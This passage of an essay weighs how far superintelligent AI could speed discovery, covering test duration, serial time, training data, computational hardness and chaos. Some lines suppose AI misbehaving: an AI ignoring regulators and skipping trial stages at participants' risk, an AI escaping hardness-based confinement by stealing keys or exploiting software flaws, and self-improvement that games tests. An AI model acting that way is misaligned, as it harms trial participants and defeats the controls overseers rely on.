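In the physical setting, the superintelligent agent is about nine times as fast as the ordinary one, which is close to the ceiling. Yet it still takes more than ten times as long as the ordinary agent takes in the digital setting. Even a perfect selector needs 902 units of time for physical research, but only 9.4 for digital research. Nearly all of this gap comes from the length of the tests, although Luuk also made the physical hypotheses depend more heavily on one another. Each physical test takes 100 units, so 902 units is about nine tests. Every agent has to confirm roughly nine hypotheses to finish, so choosing better cannot reduce the total much further.

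In two easier simulations, the agents started with 70 per cent of the hypotheses confirmed. With no useless hypotheses in the pool, the ordinary agent took 22.0 units of time and the superintelligent one 12.2, a 1.8-fold advantage. When Luuk added three useless hypotheses for each real one, the times rose to 97.8 and 13.1, and the advantage grew to 7.5-fold because the ordinary agent became much slower. An AI could therefore be far better than people at research and still make slow progress if the research consists of long tests.

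### Fewer, faster and more informative tests

In Luuk's simulation, agents run one test at a time, every test takes equally long, and each gives only a yes or a no. Luuk calls the fixed duration the model's strongest assumption. A superintelligence might invent a quicker test, but Luuk answers that someone would first have to check it against an established one, at the old speed. Researchers would need to do that check only once, though, and every later test would benefit. Luuk accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation ignores this.

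The restriction to yes-or-no results also affects the number of tests, though Luuk expects richer results to reduce it only by a constant factor. Luuk argues that the perfect selector already needs close to the fewest tests possible, but it is perfect only at picking the next single hypothesis. An experimenter can sometimes gain far more by varying many things at once, as Eberhardt and colleagues show.

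Yudkowsky and Soares propose several ways an AI could spend less time on tests. It could run many complicated tests together and untangle the results afterwards, which makes sense if the extra analysis is easy and time is short. It could also find a faster test that is equally reliable, or replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If each quick test is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 25 tests will be right about 98 per cent of the time. A laboratory with enough equipment can run all 25 at once. This approach fails when the tests share an error. If a drug affects cells in a dish differently from cells in a patient, a thousand dishes will give the same wrong answer, just as the air currents around titotal's apples would make every video misleading.

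They also suggest skipping some tests. An AI with ten plausible guesses about how something works could build a device that functions whichever guess is right. They report that engineers did something similar when they gave GPS satellites one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. This approach is sensible for satellites but works less well in medicine, where a patient cannot safely take ten candidate drugs on the chance that one works.

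One historical example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA. Planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it took 13 years and came in $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment, which shows that people can remove a bottleneck once they work on it. The project was also easier to speed up than many others would be, because many machines can read different stretches of DNA at the same time without waiting for each other's results. Even so, it finished only two years early, and researchers spent some of the earlier years developing the methods that made the last two so productive.

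Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people sometimes wait for tests they do not need. By their count, eight years passed before general relativity was first tested on new data, when astronomers observed starlight bending around the Sun during the 1919 eclipse. But the theory already explained Mercury's orbit, and careful physicists could have accepted it on that evidence. Luuk's example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012, fits this argument less well. No earlier data showed the boson clearly enough to settle whether it existed, whereas Mercury's orbit was on record before Einstein began his work.

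However, running the experiment took up little of that 48-year wait. The Large Hadron Collider had been producing high-energy collisions for little more than two years when it detected the particle. Most of the delay came from developing, funding and building accelerators powerful enough to produce it. A superintelligence might shorten those stages considerably, as Amodei suggested.

### Parallel work and serial time

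Serial time is the time a project spends on steps that must follow one another. More laboratories can shorten the rest of the project, but not its serial time. Luuk's simulation does not separate serial time from the rest, because its agents never run tests side by side, even where no hypothesis depends on another. An agent with a thousand laboratories could test most of the available hypotheses in one round, so an agent that chose hypotheses poorly would finish nearly as soon as one that chose perfectly. Luuk makes the related point that cheap and fast testing would let brute force do much of what intelligence does. Neither brute force nor intelligence removes the need to run tests in sequence when each depends on the result of the one before.

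Adding participants can speed up some medical trials but not others. Suppose researchers want to know how often a drug causes heart attacks. If about one patient in a hundred has a heart attack each year and the researchers need to observe 500 heart attacks, they can follow 10,000 people for five years or 50,000 people for one year. But if the drug damages the heart only after five years of use, a one-year trial will miss the damage even with a million participants.

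Luuk estimates that chemists take days to weeks to make a drug compound, toxicity tests take weeks to months, clinical trials take years, and long-term observation takes decades. The stages come in this order partly because early results determine a safe dose for later participants. Regulators could shorten the pauses between stages. An AI that ignored regulators could skip some stages, putting participants at risk, but it would not learn any sooner what the drug does after five years.

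Ageing is even harder to study quickly. Laboratory mice live for only two or three years, but testing whether a treatment lets 60-year-olds reach 110 takes fifty years. Researchers could instead use a proxy measure, such as a chemical marker in the blood that predicts how long people will live. An AI could search for one in stored samples from people whose later health is already on record, so finding it need not take decades. But a new treatment that improves the marker may not lengthen life. It could change the marker for reasons unrelated to ageing, and researchers cannot rule this out from old records if nobody has taken the drug before.

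AI has already sped up the design of proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step towards some drugs. The design work has usually taken a specialist weeks or months for each target. Anthropic reported in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* that its models attempted 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22 and 35 per cent of the individual designs worked. If this step takes three months of a ten-year project, doing it instantly would shorten the project by 2.5 per cent.

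Better design could save more time later on by reducing the number of failures. If it raised the share of candidates that pass trials from one in ten to one in two, a company would need an average of two candidates for each success instead of ten. Luuk's model describes this kind of gain. The time saved depends on whether the company would have tested the ten candidates one after another or all together. If it would have tested them together, better design would mostly save money and reduce patients' exposure to drugs that do not work.

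Automated laboratories can remove another part of the delay, since robots can work through the night. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that these laboratories can automate only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. They can also be prohibitively expensive, and robots that handle real materials raise safety problems that software does not. Investment and better robots may reduce these obstacles, but a robot will still have to wait for a culture to grow, and good scheduling can at most let it run other tasks in the meantime.

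Epoch AI, a research group, complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that almost nobody estimates how much time and what resources a very capable AI would need to develop a given technology. Most confident claims that an AI would produce advanced technology in days, or would need decades, therefore rest on no such estimate.

### From mathematical proofs to laboratory benches

If the length of tests limits discovery, AI should advance fastest where checking is quick, and the record of 2026 fits this. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture needed no apparatus. When a mathematician or an AI writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step against fixed rules, often within minutes. Hall points out that to check a predicted protein function, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Hall finds no comparable acceleration in drug discovery or experimental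 biology. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of test length, though, because quick checking also gives developers an endless supply of marked exercises for training their models. AI may be ahead in mathematics partly because it has learned more.

AI research falls between mathematics and biology in speed, since a typical experiment involves training a model for several hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose such experiments on eight open-ended tasks, including selecting training data and making a model resist hostile requests. The system under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent always wrote and ran the code, to separate skill in choosing experiments from skill in programming. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip common in AI research, and 120 hours in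 total. For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task was used as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 AI models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the human standard (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need ten hours of computing to reach a result for which the expert needed 23. GPT-4, from 2023, was only 0.03 times as efficient as the human standard. The efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months from 2023 until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then.

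These figures are direct evidence that better judgement can reduce the time spent on experiments. The time they measure is serial, since a single chip ran the experiments one after another. Besides choosing more promising experiments, the AI could plan shorter ones or stop one early, which Luuk's agents could not do. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely abandoned an idea midway and seldom repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance. The strongest human experts measured that variation first, so doing the same is an obvious way for the models to improve.

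In the same study, the quality of the models' final solutions, ignoring how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of these solutions, and it found no components that were new to the literature. The human experts' solutions contained none either, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models. The tasks had clear scores that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

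A researcher who could predict the result of an experiment would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. Some error is unavoidable because scores vary randomly between runs, as the researchers found when they ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each. The models have so far closed about half of the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest achievable error.

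Evidence for science as a whole comes mostly from researchers' own reports. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists and analysed some 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists estimated that AI saved them almost seven hours a week, which would be a speed-up of about 1.2 in a 40-hour week. About 44 per cent said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk.

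Amdahl's formula predicts this pattern, since speeding up one stage leaves the others taking a larger share of the time. But the survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show that AI caused the change. Codreanu and colleagues also recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. Some of the new delay comes from checking AI's work. Among scientists who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of it on checking. More reliable AI systems would reduce this part of the delay without any change in the laboratory.

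*How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study by Anthropic's economists, classified 207,000 research sessions with the company's models. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gives their scenarios for statistics and computer science, in which present AI capabilities could roughly double research output and automating every step that is not physical could multiply it by 15 or 16 at most. The economists present these figures as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts. In Amdahl's formula, a limit of 16 would mean that about 6 per cent of the work continued at its old pace. Statistics and computer science involve little physical work, so the same reasoning would give a much lower limit for a laboratory science.

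Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Of those who answered their survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often citing faster completion of research tasks. But more than half of the average scientist's requests to ChatGPT concerned reading and writing, and help with those tasks does not shorten experiments.

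### Skill that comes from practice

People can also read about a laboratory technique and still be unable to perform it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no statistically significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Those models are now more than a year old, and a non-significant result does not show that their help was useless. The trial also tested AI as an adviser to beginners, not as the operator of its own equipment. Still, the trial would probably have found a clear improvement if beginners lacked only written advice.

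In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) claims that a similar need for practice will hold back AI in most kinds of work. Reed argues in five steps against a popular forecast in which AI systems take over AI research inside a data centre, rapidly improve themselves and emerge superhuman at everything.

1. Nobody, human or machine, becomes good at most tasks without practising them.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have descriptions and advice but no record of anyone actually performing the task.
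3. Learning more efficiently from data does not help when the relevant data do not exist.
4. Simulations cannot supply the missing data, because they leave out what real customers, voters and rivals know and want.
5. Therefore AI will become superhuman at most tasks only as people put it to work in the world, which takes time.

Reed compares current training for most work to preparing a chess program with commentary instead of games. Programming is Reed's main exception, since the internet contains the programs themselves as well as commentary on them. Tests inside the data centre are a poor substitute for the real task. According to Reed, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the programming benchmark SWE-bench. An AI that improved itself against such tests might become excellent at tests and little else. The essay's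 title refers to this danger through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, reaches a different conclusion in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Davidson agrees that a trained system usually transfers badly to new tasks, but argues that a method of learning transfers well. A network trained to play chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's training method produced networks that mastered both games. Engineers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images and sound. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival on the savannah, and people now use it for string theory. The self-improving AI could therefore leave the data centre without knowing every job, as long as it had found a way of learning at least as efficient as a person's.

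Davidson then estimates how long it would take to collect material for AI to learn from. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, four months would yield more than 300 years of experience per occupation. Skills specific to one person's job would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to follow that person. Companies might also refuse to share their data, though Davidson expects high prices, exclusive agreements and competition to persuade most of them. In competitive industries, Davidson guesses, AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the rapid improvement in the data centre.

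Davidson concedes that a shortage of data would slow that improvement too. When an AI invents a new technique, its successors have no tutorials or examples to learn it from. Once AI surpasses the best people, it can no longer improve by imitating them and has to produce better examples itself. But Davidson argues that these problems slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress can still accelerate. If three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50 per cent delay makes them take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each is still twice as fast as the one before. Davidson would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the total time. The example assumes that the percentage delay does not grow from one step to the next, and there is no evidence yet from any system that has gone through several such steps.

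Davidson and Reed disagree less than their titles suggest. Davidson's plan depends on data from real workplaces, as Reed says it must, and Davidson allows that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Reed told Transformer, for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that AI needs such data even to master researching new models. TasteVal gives Reed some support, since the models became less efficient when they could not see how their work would be scored. When they could see this, however, the best models were already better than the experts at choosing experiments.

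The remaining dispute is mostly about how long practice takes, and the difference between parallel and serial time matters here too. For a job such as bookkeeping or customer service, where mistakes show up within days, Davidson's thousand recordings would contain many examples of actions and their results. If a thousand company directors wore cameras for four months, they would supply 300 years of footage, but none of it would show both a decision and its consequences five years later. Old company records contain many such pairs, and an AI could learn from them immediately, but they cover only the kinds of decision that people have already made.

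## Replacing experiments with computation

If researchers know the laws that govern a system, they can in principle calculate the result of an experiment instead of running it. Physicists have known the laws that matter for ordinary chemistry and materials since the 1920s, and any AI that can read has access to them. titotal, who replied to Yudkowsky's webcam story, agrees but doubts that knowing these laws helps as much as it seems to.

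1. The exact equation for a group of electrons takes an amount of calculation that grows exponentially with their number.
2. Practical calculations therefore use approximations, which give up accuracy to save time.
3. For a given computer and a given amount of time, some approximation is the most accurate possible, and no intelligence can improve on it.
4. For some purposes, even that approximation will be too inaccurate.
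5. In those cases, an AI has to do the experiment.

### The band gap of a crystal

titotal's example comes from the physics of semiconductors. An electron in a semiconductor cannot have just any energy. There is a forbidden range, and its width, the band gap, determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. titotal asks how long a computer would need to calculate the band gap of any material, including ones it has never met, to within 1 per cent.

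The answer follows from a single equation, which Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. Its solution, the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Because electrons repel one another, physicists cannot solve the equation for each electron separately. If they divide space into a grid of ten points in each dimension, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, two electrons have a million possible arrangements, and N electrons have 10³ᴺ. The smallest repeating unit of table salt has 28 electrons, so its wavefunction on this grid consists of 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

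Many of these numbers are redundant, because electrons are identical and swapping two of them gives no new information. There are 28!, or about 3 × 10²⁹, ways to order 28 electrons. Removing the duplicates still leaves more than 10⁵⁴ numbers.

Physicists usually solve an easier problem instead. Density functional theory (DFT) works with the density of electrons at each point in space, which takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* that nothing is lost in principle. But the exchange-correlation functional, the term that covers the subtler effects electrons have on one another, has no known formula, so every DFT calculation has to approximate it.

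The simplest approximation, LDA, treats the electrons at each point as part of a uniform gas. GW, a more elaborate method, goes beyond DFT and accounts for how the other electrons weaken the forces on any one of them. The running time grows roughly as N³ for LDA and N⁴ for GW, where N is the number of outer electrons. titotal assumes that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on 128 processor cores, and ignores all differences between the methods except the power of N.

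| Method | 100 electrons | 1,000 electrons | 10,000 electrons | Accuracy of the band gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 1 minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years | Often too small by a factor of two or more |
| GW | 1.7 hours | 1.9 years | 19,000 years | Sometimes exact, but 7 to 11 per cent off for some simple crystals |

When computing time grows as the fourth power of the number of electrons (N⁴), a machine 10,000 times as fast can handle only ten times as many electrons. GW falls short of the target accuracy even when there is time to run it. In the comparison titotal uses, the most accurate version was off by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

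titotal concludes that no current technique can guarantee 1 per cent, and asks how anyone could be sure that a superintelligence would find one that can. It is a fair question, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that it would not. The table describes two algorithms that people happen to have invented. It doesn't show where the limit on all possible algorithms lies.

### Learned approximations

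Machine learning has already reduced these running times. In *mlGW*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on finished GW calculations to predict how GW would correct a DFT result. A second network replaced the DFT calculation. Together, the networks predicted the band gap of a silicon cluster with 109,768 outer electrons. Nearly all the work took about 19,800 core-hours, or six and a half days on titotal's 128 cores. GW would have needed about 280 million years by the N⁴ rule.

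This is a gain in speed only, because the network reproduces GW's results, including their errors. On crystals, its corrections differed from GW's by an average of 0.013 electronvolts (eV), which is small compared with silicon's gap of about 1.1 eV. For a defect in diamond, Zhang and colleagues had to retrain the network on similar defects, and the average error was still 0.14 eV. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (Carvalho, Marif and colleagues, 2026) used a single learned correction to bring DFT results, which take little computation, close to measured values. The corrected results were about as accurate as GW's. For band gaps, then, machine learning has matched GW's accuracy with much less computation but has not clearly exceeded it.

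Skala, a functional from Microsoft, improves accuracy. Luise and colleagues trained a neural network to supply the exchange-correlation term and tested it on 55 sets of standard chemistry problems. Its weighted average error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, against 3.23 for the best established functional they compared. That functional is a hybrid, a class that took three to six times as long as Skala to evaluate the exchange-correlation term. titotal had expected machine learning to bring mainly speed, but allowed that a better exchange-correlation term might also improve accuracy.

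Chemists usually aim for an error below 1 kilocalorie per mole. Even an error of 1 in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold at room temperature. On a standard set of 76 barriers, Skala's average error was 1.75, which changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 19. One of the older hybrids did better, with an average error of 1.22.

Skala was trained on about 400,000 energy differences, most of them calculated rather than measured. Slow methods can model small molecules very accurately, and the network carries some of that accuracy over to larger ones. This suggests that an AI could improve its approximations without a laboratory. The approach works less well where electrons interact so strongly that the slow methods also fail, and Luise and colleagues expect such cases to need new scientific advances. They concentrated on molecules without metals such as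 iron or copper and did not test Skala on the band gaps of crystals, so their work does not settle titotal's question.

Some of the error comes from treating the atoms as fixed, not from the treatment of electrons. The atoms in diamond vibrate even at absolute zero, which lowers the band gap by about 0.41 eV, or 7 per cent, so ignoring the vibrations may account for much of the 8 per cent error for diamond. When Zhang and colleagues included them, they calculated a reduction of 0.49 eV. The 0.08 eV difference is about 1.5 per cent of the gap, which alone exceeds titotal's target.

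Unlike a perfect crystal, a real block of silicon contains impurities, and its band gap also depends on temperature and pressure. As titotal points out, even an exact solution of Schrödinger's equation can't give the right answer for that block until someone has measured all three. In a chaotic system, the measurements would have to be impossibly precise.

Rough calculations can still save many experiments. If each of three rounds of simulation eliminates 90 per cent of the candidates, a laboratory that would have tested 10,000 materials has to test only ten. In Luuk's terms, the simulations raise the share of hypotheses that are productive. They do so only if they rarely discard good candidates. Luise and colleagues observe that present methods also pass too many bad ones, a large fraction of which then fail in the laboratory.

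The exponential growth in computing resources in titotal's first premise applies to ordinary computers. Ten qubits, the units of a quantum computer, have 1,024 basic states, enough to represent one electron's position on the grid. So 280 qubits could hold the wavefunction that takes 10⁸⁴ numbers to store on an ordinary computer. titotal thinks quantum computers might eventually solve some problems of this kind. But they would need many more qubits to correct errors, and finding a system's lowest-energy state can be hard even for them.

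### AlphaFold and its training data

The best-known case of an AI replacing a measurement is the prediction of protein shapes. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could predict it without planet-sized supercomputers. In 2020 Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods. The company later released predictions for about 200 million proteins. AlphaFold made its predictions without simulating the motion of the atoms, so the computing power needed for a simulation was a poor guide to how much was needed to predict the shape.

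But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out and deposited in a public archive since 1971. It also compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives for clues to its shape, because two amino acids that tend to change together across species often touch in the folded protein. An invented protein has no such relatives. Natural proteins may also be unusually easy cases, because evolution favours chains that fold reliably.

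When a reader offered AlphaFold as a counterexample, titotal replied that it showed only that the limit for folding was higher than people had thought. titotal also suspected that the older folding methods were easier to improve on because they relied on human rules of thumb, whereas the equation behind band gaps is known exactly. Skala has since weakened this second point by improving on functionals that physicists had refined for decades.

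The supply of training data is a more lasting difficulty. AlphaFold depended on half a century of protein measurements, and Skala on a slow calculation that is accurate for small cases. No accurate calculation exists, even for small cases, of a new drug's effects after five years of use, and the record of past trials is much smaller than the protein archive.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Keith Adams, who worked at Facebook's AI laboratory in its early days, makes a more general argument in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by the best possible algorithm for it, regardless of who or what devises it, so the limits they describe apply to a superintelligence as much as to a person. Adams proposes using hard problems to confine AI systems, as cryptographers use them to protect messages, and expects naturally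 occurring hard problems to confine AIs anyway. He wrote before October 2026, when one of the field's main assumptions about hardness turned out to be false.

The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. In 3-SAT, the standard example from NP, the input is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" and "not A or C or D". The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each letter satisfies every condition. With 100 letters there are about 10³⁰ choices, but checking any one of them takes a moment.

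3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

Even if they are right, the consequences for an AI are limited, because an algorithm counts as fast only if it is fast on every input. Random 3-SAT problems with few conditions per letter nearly always have a solution, and those with many nearly always have none. The difficult ones cluster around 4.3 conditions per letter. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is as hard as anything in NP. Yet mathematicians have found a route through 85,900 points for a problem in chip manufacturing and proved that it is the shortest. If the direct way between two cities is never longer than a detour, a fast algorithm can always find a route at most 50 per cent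 longer than the shortest.

Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that an efficient way to calculate the exact functional for every system of electrons would also solve every problem in NP efficiently. But the materials engineers want may not be among the hard cases, and engineers rarely need an exact answer. Conversely, a problem can belong to P and still be infeasible in practice, as a GW calculation is for 10,000 electrons in titotal's table.

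Adams's comparison with cryptography therefore needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. A code is useful only if it is hard to break for almost every key, not just for the hardest one. An AI might also avoid the hard problem by stealing the key or exploiting a mistake in the software.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many results about hardness relied on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of letters and c is a fixed positive number. As of August 2026, progress on 3-SAT was consistent with the hypothesis. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems, gave the record as about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 letters, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, compared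 with about 10³⁰ for trying every choice. For 1,000 letters, it is still about 10¹¹⁶ steps.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the hypothesis. In Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the company reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from less important factors, it is

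2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The O allows for a constant multiplier. As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed c, but this happens extremely slowly. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ letters and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store an input that large. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use to solve such problems.

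3-SAT is therefore as hard in practice as before, but several theoretical conclusions have lost their support. One was that finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network takes exponential time in the worst case. Another was that no method of finding a group of k mutual acquaintances is much faster than checking every group of that size. The stronger version of the hypothesis, which was refuted along with it, had supported the claim that the standard method of counting the edits between two texts is close to the fastest possible. These conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but they need new arguments.

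Fortnow adds that the new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates so many extra letters that the gain disappears. Whether P equals NP also remains open, so the refutation does not disprove the main premise of Adams's argument, that P ≠ NP.

It does weaken one common reason for believing that a problem is hard, which is that many clever people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-author on the blog, reviews two other such beliefs that proved wrong in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Researchers had widely believed that deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero takes about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points takes about n³. Anthropic reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. All else being equal, the first improvement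 would save less than 2 per cent of the steps on a list of a billion numbers.

Gasarch also believed P ≠ NP because a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would make everything in NP easy, a reason he found more convincing than past failures. The three beliefs that were overturned had no comparable support. AI has not overturned every expectation of difficulty either. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in early October, but Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (2026) that its AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it tried.

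A proof can establish that no faster method exists, which past failures to find one cannot. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. Gasarch recounts in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) how Google DeepMind lowered the exponent to 2.37117 in August 2026 and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In November, OpenAI proved that any method built only from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. The proof covers such methods even if nobody has thought of them yet, but it doesn't cover methods that work on the binary digits of the numbers, which might still be faster. Nobody has proved a limit of this kind for calculating a band gap to within 1 per cent.

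## Chaotic systems and predictions that change what they predict

Some forecasts would fail even if an AI had unlimited computing power. In a chaotic system, any error in measuring the present soon grows until the forecast is useless. Forecasts about people can also fail because people who hear them may change what they do.

### A ball between three disks

Heninger illustrates chaos with a simplified pinball machine in an essay for AI Impacts, the research group that also published *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Three round disks, each of radius R, stand in a triangle, at least a distance L apart. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A player launches the ball once and tries to make it bounce among the disks for as long as possible.

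Suppose the ball's path would pass a distance b to one side of a disk's centre. The ball hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and leaves at an angle of 2θ to the line on which it arrived. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db further to the side, hits at a slightly different angle, θ + dθ. For small differences, db = R cos θ dθ. After the bounce the two paths spread apart at an angle of 2dθ, so by the time the balls reach the next disk they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1,

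new separation ≥ 2L dθ = 2L db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the separation by at least 5. Uncertainty about a single ball grows the same way, because the two paths could be two guesses about where it is. If the uncertainty starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, it grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a forecaster who expected the ball to hit the middle of a disk could not rule out a complete miss.

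Measuring the ball's starting position five times as accurately lets the forecaster predict only one more bounce. The table gives the largest number of bounces before the uncertainty reaches 2 cm.

| Initial uncertainty | Bounces, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | about 3 |
| 1 micrometre | about 6 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ metres (an atom's width) | about 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | about 22 |

Heninger concludes that nobody could ever predict more than 12 bounces, because quantum mechanics forbids placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width. This limit is too low for a steel ball. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a more exact position means a less exact velocity, but the effect shrinks as mass grows. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the best compromise is an uncertainty in position of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which gives the last row of the table. The roughness and heat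 of the disks would probably matter sooner, so the true limit may be between 12 and 22 bounces. The correction still supports Heninger's main point, since ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

The same arithmetic applies to any system in which errors grow at a steady exponential rate λ. If the initial error is δ and the largest tolerable error is Δ, the forecast lasts for a time

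T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The length of a forecast grows with the logarithm of its initial accuracy, so each extra unit of time requires the forecaster to divide the initial error by the same factor again. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a paper from an AI conference, demonstrates this with a rule that repeatedly squares a number and subtracts 1.9. A forecast that starts from a number accurate to one part in ten billion stays roughly right for 49 steps. Making that number a million times more accurate extends the forecast to 74 steps. In an example with three bodies attracting one another by gravity, improving the accuracy from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³⁵ metres makes the forecast only 5.6 times as long.

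### Weather beyond two weeks

The weather is the standard example of chaos outside games. Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that simulations become useless after about ten days because they then do worse than historical averages for the same place. Other writers put the prediction horizon at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that figure to a 1966 study in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. More recent estimates are a little longer. One group calculated in 2019 that reducing current errors in the starting conditions tenfold would extend skilful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Experiments that compare nearly identical runs of a detailed model give about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them. Averaging many forecasts, which cancels some of their random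 errors, keeps a little skill for about 23 days.

The weather may also have a stricter limit than pinball. In the pinball game, better measurement always lets you predict further ahead, because errors of every size grow at the same rate. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a system in which smaller errors grow faster. Suppose that errors the size of a continent take eight days to ruin a forecast, smaller errors take four days to grow to that size, still smaller ones take two days to grow to the second size, and so on. The total, 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + …, never exceeds 16 days, however small the first error is. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect. If the atmosphere works this way, there is a limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, and better measurement can't extend it much.

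AI models have changed weather forecasting since about 2022 but have not clearly broken this limit. They learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather and now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an older estimate that forecasting from past data alone would need 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today. Neural networks use another method, so this apparent limit on forecasting did not apply to them.

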